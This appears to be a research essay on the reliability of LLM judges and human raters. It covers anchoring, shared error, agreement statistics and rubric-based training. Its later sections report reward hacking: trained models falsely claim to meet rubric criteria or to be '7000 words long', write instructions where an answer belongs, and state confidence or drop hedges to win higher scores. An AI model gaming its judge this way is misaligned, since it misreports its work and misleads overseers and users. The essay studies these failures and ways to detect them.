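Showing raters the same earlier score beside every item pulls all their ratings in one direction. If the score instead varies randomly between items, it shifts the ratings by different amounts on different items, and all the raters share those shifts. If several judges saw the same random scores and reacted as GPT-4.1 did in Infobip's summarization test, they would share an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which would make them agree more.

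Scored examples mostly seem to change how a judge uses the scale. In an extreme case, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 55 scripts of short physics essays (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). When the judges had only a marking scheme, their average mark was 12.9 points out of 100 away from the human mark. Adding scored essays from across the range of human marks cut the error to 3.2 points, but the rank correlation with human marks was close to zero both times.

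The human markers didn't agree with each other either, so this doesn't prove that the judges were unable to tell good essays from poor ones. The markers' ICC was 0.035. Two people's marks for the same script differed by 6.8 points on average, and two marks picked at random from the whole pile would have differed by about 6.9 if the marks followed a bell curve. The markers had almost no shared opinion of quality for a judge to match, but they did have a typical mark, which the judges could see from the examples.

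Raters who see one another's scores can agree more without changing their average. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that three experts rated the news summaries in SummEval twice, and could see the others' first scores in the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. In the model, if three raters each move halfway toward their panel's average for every item, the intraclass correlation (ICC) rises from 1/3 to 5/7, but every average stays the same. The experts may also have corrected real mistakes, but the rise in agreement can't show whether they did.

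The ICC also depends on which outputs are tested. If the variance of quality drops from 1 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the ICC falls from 1/3 to 1/9. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that marked responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The judge's reliability on one standard measure was 0.52, but an error-free scorer would have got the same value on those responses. Agreement figures from listening tests with different sets of speech systems are therefore not comparable.

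### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging over k raters divides the noise variance by k but leaves shared variance alone. If the same raters score every item, leniency adds the same amount to each average and doesn't affect the correlation with quality, which is

correlation = √(V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(shared) + V(noise) / k))

With all the variances at 1, the correlation is 0.58 for one rater, 0.67 for five and 0.70 for 25, and it never gets above 0.71. Without the shared variance, the correlation is 0.71 for one rater and 0.91 for five. So in this example, one rater who hasn't seen the reference does as well as an unlimited panel of raters who have.

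Averaging across raters also does not remove a shift that is the same for every item. If every rater scores half a point too high, the panel's average is half a point too high. The ranking stays the same, but more outputs reach a fixed pass mark.

When Yeadon and colleagues gave a panel of five judges false solutions to 1,151 physics questions, the judges made a large shared error. The panel's average error rose from 12.7% to 31.6% of the available marks. The individual judges' errors averaged 32.0%, so combining their scores barely reduced the error. On many questions, the panel was wrong by 80% to 100% of the marks, which can happen only if nearly all the judges rejected a correct answer together. The panel still ranked the answers fairly well, though its rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

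Judges can share errors without a reference in the prompt, presumably because they learned similar standards in training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok-4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama-3.3-70B with people on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The first three columns of figures in the table are their average correlations between two raters. The last is a standard estimate, calculated here, of how well a very large panel of such judges would match a very large panel of people:

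panel correlation = r(judge, person) / √(r(judge, judge) × r(person, person))

| What the raters scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Acceptability of the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |

On the last two qualities, more than half of the variance that the judges shared was unrelated to what people agreed on. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with one another would have missed this, because they did so about as well as people did. The problem was smaller for task requirements, which a rater can check.

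Mukherjee and colleagues are probably too pessimistic in concluding that no number of these judges would match even one person on hallucinations or language. They assumed that each extra judge adds a fixed fraction of the previous gain, but the gains from averaging out noise shrink more slowly than that. Under the variance model, about eight similar judges would predict other people's scores for hallucinations as well as one person does, but even an unlimited panel would fall just short for language.

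Agreement between judges is still a useful clue to their quality. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), models whose essay scores agreed more with other models' scores also agreed more with human scores (rank correlation 0.93). Developers might use agreement to find the weakest judges in a group, but it doesn't show that the best ones are good. In the same study, essay length matched the human scores better than any model's scores did.

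### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a number shifts every rating by the same fraction, but the eight judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* shifted by very different amounts. The variance of their average shifts is about 0.05. If a judge's shift is unrelated to its usual leniency, the earlier score adds that 0.05 to the variance between judges and reduces their agreement.

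The pull may also differ between items. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 experiments with 3,552 adults in which anchors had more influence when people's judgments were noisier. Suppose raters would give a 4 to an answer that is hard to judge and a 3.5 to one that is easy to judge, and both appear beside a 2. If the first score moves halfway to the 2 and the second moves a tenth of the way, they become 3 and 3.35, so their order reverses, which could not happen if the pull were uniform.

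Leniency isn't always constant either, and when it varies with essay quality, subtracting a single number from a judge's scores can't correct it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to people, in two of four sets of English essays. The pattern was reversed in another set.

Most scales also have only a few steps and a fixed top. Pulling scores of 3, 4 and 5 halfway toward 5 gives 4, 4.5 and 5, and a rater limited to whole numbers must give two of those outputs the same score. If the pull is so strong that every rater gives every output a 5, the raters agree perfectly, but the item variance is zero and the ICC can't be calculated. A uniform pull near the top of a scale can therefore destroy information that it would preserve under the model.

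### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A study needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reference point. This can be correctness for tasks with a right answer, but other tasks usually need ratings from people who haven't seen the reference, and the choice of people matters. Narayanan compared SummEval's three experts with five crowd workers who rated the same 1,600 summaries. Each panel's average ratings were reliable, at about 0.8 where 1 is perfect, but the two panels' averages correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07. Scores from Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's.

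So at least one panel was consistently measuring something other than what the researchers wanted. The crowd's ratings depended on which article a summary came from, but hardly at all on which system wrote it, so they were of little use for comparing systems. This doesn't establish that the experts were right, and they were able to copy one another in their second round.

A judge's scores can be unsafe to use uncorrected even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges and counted how often a statistical test found a difference that didn't exist. On Likert scales, these false alarms were most common when the ICC between judge and people was around 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little noise.

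Arawjo's remedy is to have people score a random sample of the outputs, at least 30 per system, and use it to estimate the bias. In its basic form, the correction is:

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Correcting the judges' average with human scores removes a shift that all the judges share, which adding more judges can't do. The corrected average is also more precise than an average of the human scores alone. With 1,000 outputs, 50 human scores and a correlation of 0.71 between judge and human scores, it is about as precise as an average of 95 human scores.

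Repeated ratings separate noise from lasting disagreement. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Differences between essays made up 60% of the variance and differences in leniency 17%. Most of the rest was consistent disagreement about particular essays, and only 8% was variation between repeats. Rescoring with the same judge can average out only that 8%, and it can't reveal a consistent bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring responses in a particular position.

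Finally, researchers should randomly assign raters to one of several reference points or to a group with none. Comparing each group's scores with those of the group without a reference shows how far each reference moves the scores. Comparing agreement among raters who share a reference with agreement among raters who don't shows how much agreement depends on the shared reference. If a study uses only two references, one of them could be unusual, so drawing conclusions about references in general requires many of them, just as it requires many items and raters.

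## Whether a rated system could exploit these shifts

In nearly all the experiments so far, raters scored existing outputs, so the systems could not adapt to the ratings. But developers also train systems on ratings, which makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A system can therefore learn to exploit raters' reference points without anyone intending it.

A rated system can exploit a reference point if three conditions hold. First, the system can influence the reference point or how its own output compares with it. Second, the resulting shift in ratings has a predictable direction. Third, the shift changes a decision that matters, such as which system wins a contest, which answers pass or which behaviour training reinforces.

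Shifting every score equally can change which outputs pass a fixed mark but not how they rank, while an unequal shift can change both. Suppose replies A, B and C deserve 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2, and the pass mark is 4. Adding 0.2 to every score makes B pass and leaves the ranking unchanged. If something in B's text instead raises only B's score by 0.5, B gets 4.4, so it passes and ranks above C.

Training usually works more like a ranking than a pass mark. In GRPO, a common training method, the system writes several responses to one prompt, and the software compares each response's score with the group's average. Adding 0.2 to every score also raises the average by 0.2, so the comparison doesn't change. The system can learn only from a shift that differs between those responses.

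### Who controls each reference point

| Reference point | Who sets it | What the rated system can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and level descriptions | Study designer | Whether its output seems to fit the top level |
| Reference answer | Study designer | How closely its output resembles the reference |
| Range of quality | Organiser and other entrants | Its own place in the range |
| Earlier score | Evaluation pipeline | The draft that earned the score |
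| Numbers and claims inside the output | The system | All of it |

A chatbot can't change a five-point scale to a ten-point one or rewrite the reference answer. The people who write the instructions have more influence over the ratings, since even small changes to a rubric (the written scoring criteria) can shift a judge's preferences.

The range of quality is hard to exploit because widening it can raise a system's rating without improving its rank. Suppose three speech systems have qualities of 70, 80 and 90, and listeners follow the range-frequency formula with equal weights. The middle system gets a 3 and the best gets a 5. If the middle system's developers also enter a deliberately poor system with a quality of 40, their main entry rises to about 3.9, but the best system still wins with a 5. The extra entry could help only if the organisers used a fixed pass mark or treated small gaps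 as ties. Organisers can prevent this tactic by limiting each team to one entry.

A system also has little opportunity to exploit an earlier score. In Infobip's experiment, a note containing an earlier score lowered most judges' scores, so a system would usually benefit from hiding its earlier scores. A chatbot normally can't hide them, although an AI agent that keeps its own log might be able to.

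A rated system could still try to influence its rating through its own output. It can write "confidence: 10/10" at the end of every reply, and the developer may not notice that the judge is reading that line.

### Replies that state their own confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on reward models, which learn from human preferences to give each response a single score for use in training. They added a randomly chosen stated confidence to two copies of the same response, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad. The paper shows the size of the preference only in a chart.

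A judge should take a system's stated confidence into account if the system says 9 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong. But if training rewards saying 9, the system may learn to say it every time, and its stated confidence will no longer help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues' training experiments suggest that this happens. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, and changed only the reward model. The systems' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well after training with an ordinary reward model than after training with one that had learned to score poor responses higher when they stated low confidence.

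Wording can have a similar effect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) covers five LLM judges from 2023 and 2024, which marked answers right or wrong with a reference answer in view. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Confident wording didn't help. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the answers that had it. With most of these judges, a system would gain by leaving out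 its doubts, but not by claiming certainty.

The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's replies to GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's replies.

Tone hardly affected people marking the same kind of answers. Three people marked 100 plain answers with 87.3% accuracy, three marked confident versions with 87.3%, and three marked doubtful versions with 87.0%. Nine people is a small sample, and having reference answers gave them little reason to rely on tone, but the LLM judges had them too.

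People may react more to an answer's wording and length when they have nothing to check it against. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), more confident wording made people think an answer was more likely to be right. Longer explanations had the same effect but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that human preference data contain a bias against hedged text but none in favour of confident text. The hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways.

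None of these tests on people used a number that the system had given itself. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment that came closer. Participants saw an AI answer either with or without the system's stated probability of being correct, but the experiment measured how they revised their own answers and didn't ask them to rate the AI's. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people rated their trust in a system after seeing factuality scores, but the scores came from the interface. Trust rose among people who had started with little and fell among those who had started with a lot, which may partly be regression to the mean.

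Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people rate the same reply with a high self-assigned score, a low one or none. The effect of claims such as "better than 95% of replies" also appears to be untested, both on people and on LLM judges. How people would respond is hard to predict, because they interpret such numbers differently. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took a confidence percentage as the chance that the whole response was correct, while others took it as the share of the response that was accurate.

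The nearest human evidence comes from job appraisals. Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied a company where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own. When an unplanned event made the self-ratings unavailable to managers, their ratings matched the self-ratings less closely. Managers also gave lower scores overall, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why self appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025). This is consistent with generous self-ratings raising managers' scores, though other things may have changed at the same time. Managers also know their staff and have to work with them afterwards, unlike someone rating a chatbot's reply.

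Developers can often remove a stated score before judging. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained a model to evaluate its own answers, but cut the self-evaluation out before the judge saw the response. This works when the score is in a separate block, but a claim that runs through the whole answer is harder to remove.

### Level descriptions as targets

Many developers now train systems on rubric scores. In the usual version, an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

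reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all positive criteria)

One rubric, for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, includes criteria worth 10, 9 and 4 points. If those were the only three, a response that met the 10-point and 4-point criteria would earn 14/23, or about 0.61. Some rubrics also subtract points for specific faults. Each criterion works like the description of the top level on a two-level scale, since it describes what a response must do to earn the points.

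The system being trained usually sees only the question and learns from its scores what the rubric rewards. It may learn to give the explanation that a criterion requires, or to write something that the judge mistakes for that explanation.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw the second outcome when they trained small Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They first trained one model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric, then trained it on the judge's scores. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses as claiming, for example, to be correct or to meet the criteria.

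One response to a request for a physics derivation described the derivation without giving it. The response claimed to be "at least 7000 words long" and to meet the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The claimed length was almost certainly false, because 7,000 words would normally exceed the judge's reading limit. A response from a differently trained model contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

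The researchers then had the same judge rescore the flagged responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each criterion. The average over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The differently trained model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but that comparison is limited because the search had flagged just 1.7% of that model's responses and the rest kept their original scores.

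In another run, the model learned to write instructions for answering a question instead of an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance. The judge gave this 30 out of 30. The model had come very close to learning the wording of the scale's top level without the quality it describes.

A better judge should catch empty claims. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and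 21% with the stronger one.

But even the model trained with the stronger judge seemed to give worse medical answers than the untrained model. When the three reference models compared the two models' responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

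Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content was responsible. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalized unwanted material. They didn't train on a more balanced rubric, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical questions. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to the message "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

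The researchers could predict the direction of this change before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase changed it by about 1. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward.

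The damage doesn't extend to every subject. Two judges that saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue but the untrained one in medicine. In science they disagreed: DeepSeek almost always chose the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained one about 90% of the time. All of these gaps also come from language models' judgments, since physicians wrote the medical criteria but did not apply them.

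### The case for fixed, published reference points

A rater without a rubric still has preferences that a system can learn, so the risk of exploitation is not a reason to drop explicit criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response praised itself, a preference that appeared in no rubric. The model's score on HealthBench fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

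Keeping a criterion secret is therefore weak protection, because a model can learn from its scores what the criterion rewards. But the model must first produce the rewarded behaviour by chance. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four preferences in each of two kinds of task, and the model exploited six of the eight. They think the behaviours rewarded by the other two, such as using blessing phrases when following instructions, were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

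Published criteria also let other people check the marking. Chen, Han and colleagues argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) that explicit criteria make an assessment transparent because anyone can see which parts of a judgment produced the total. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In about a third, the criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted a response that met only one, which a single overall score would have hidden. Xia, Xu and Shi likewise found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) that some parts of a rubric score fell during training while the total rose.

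A fixed reference point is useful for spotting change even if it is biased. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge throughout training. If one judge always scores half a point too high, the gap between them stays at half a point. A gap that keeps growing suggests that the system is learning to exploit the training judge. If the developers changed the rubric or the scale halfway through, they couldn't tell whether the system or the measurement had changed.

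A reference response can help in the same way. *CARE* (2026) treats a response as suspect when it gets about the same rubric score as the reference but is clearly worse. The developers can then rewrite the faulty criterion or add a new one.

These checks work only if they use something the system hasn't trained on. A developer could publish the scale, the level descriptions and a few scored examples, so that raters and outsiders know the standard, and hold back a separate set of questions and criteria for testing. Testing this way revealed the drop on the physicians' criteria, which happened while the score optimized in training rose.
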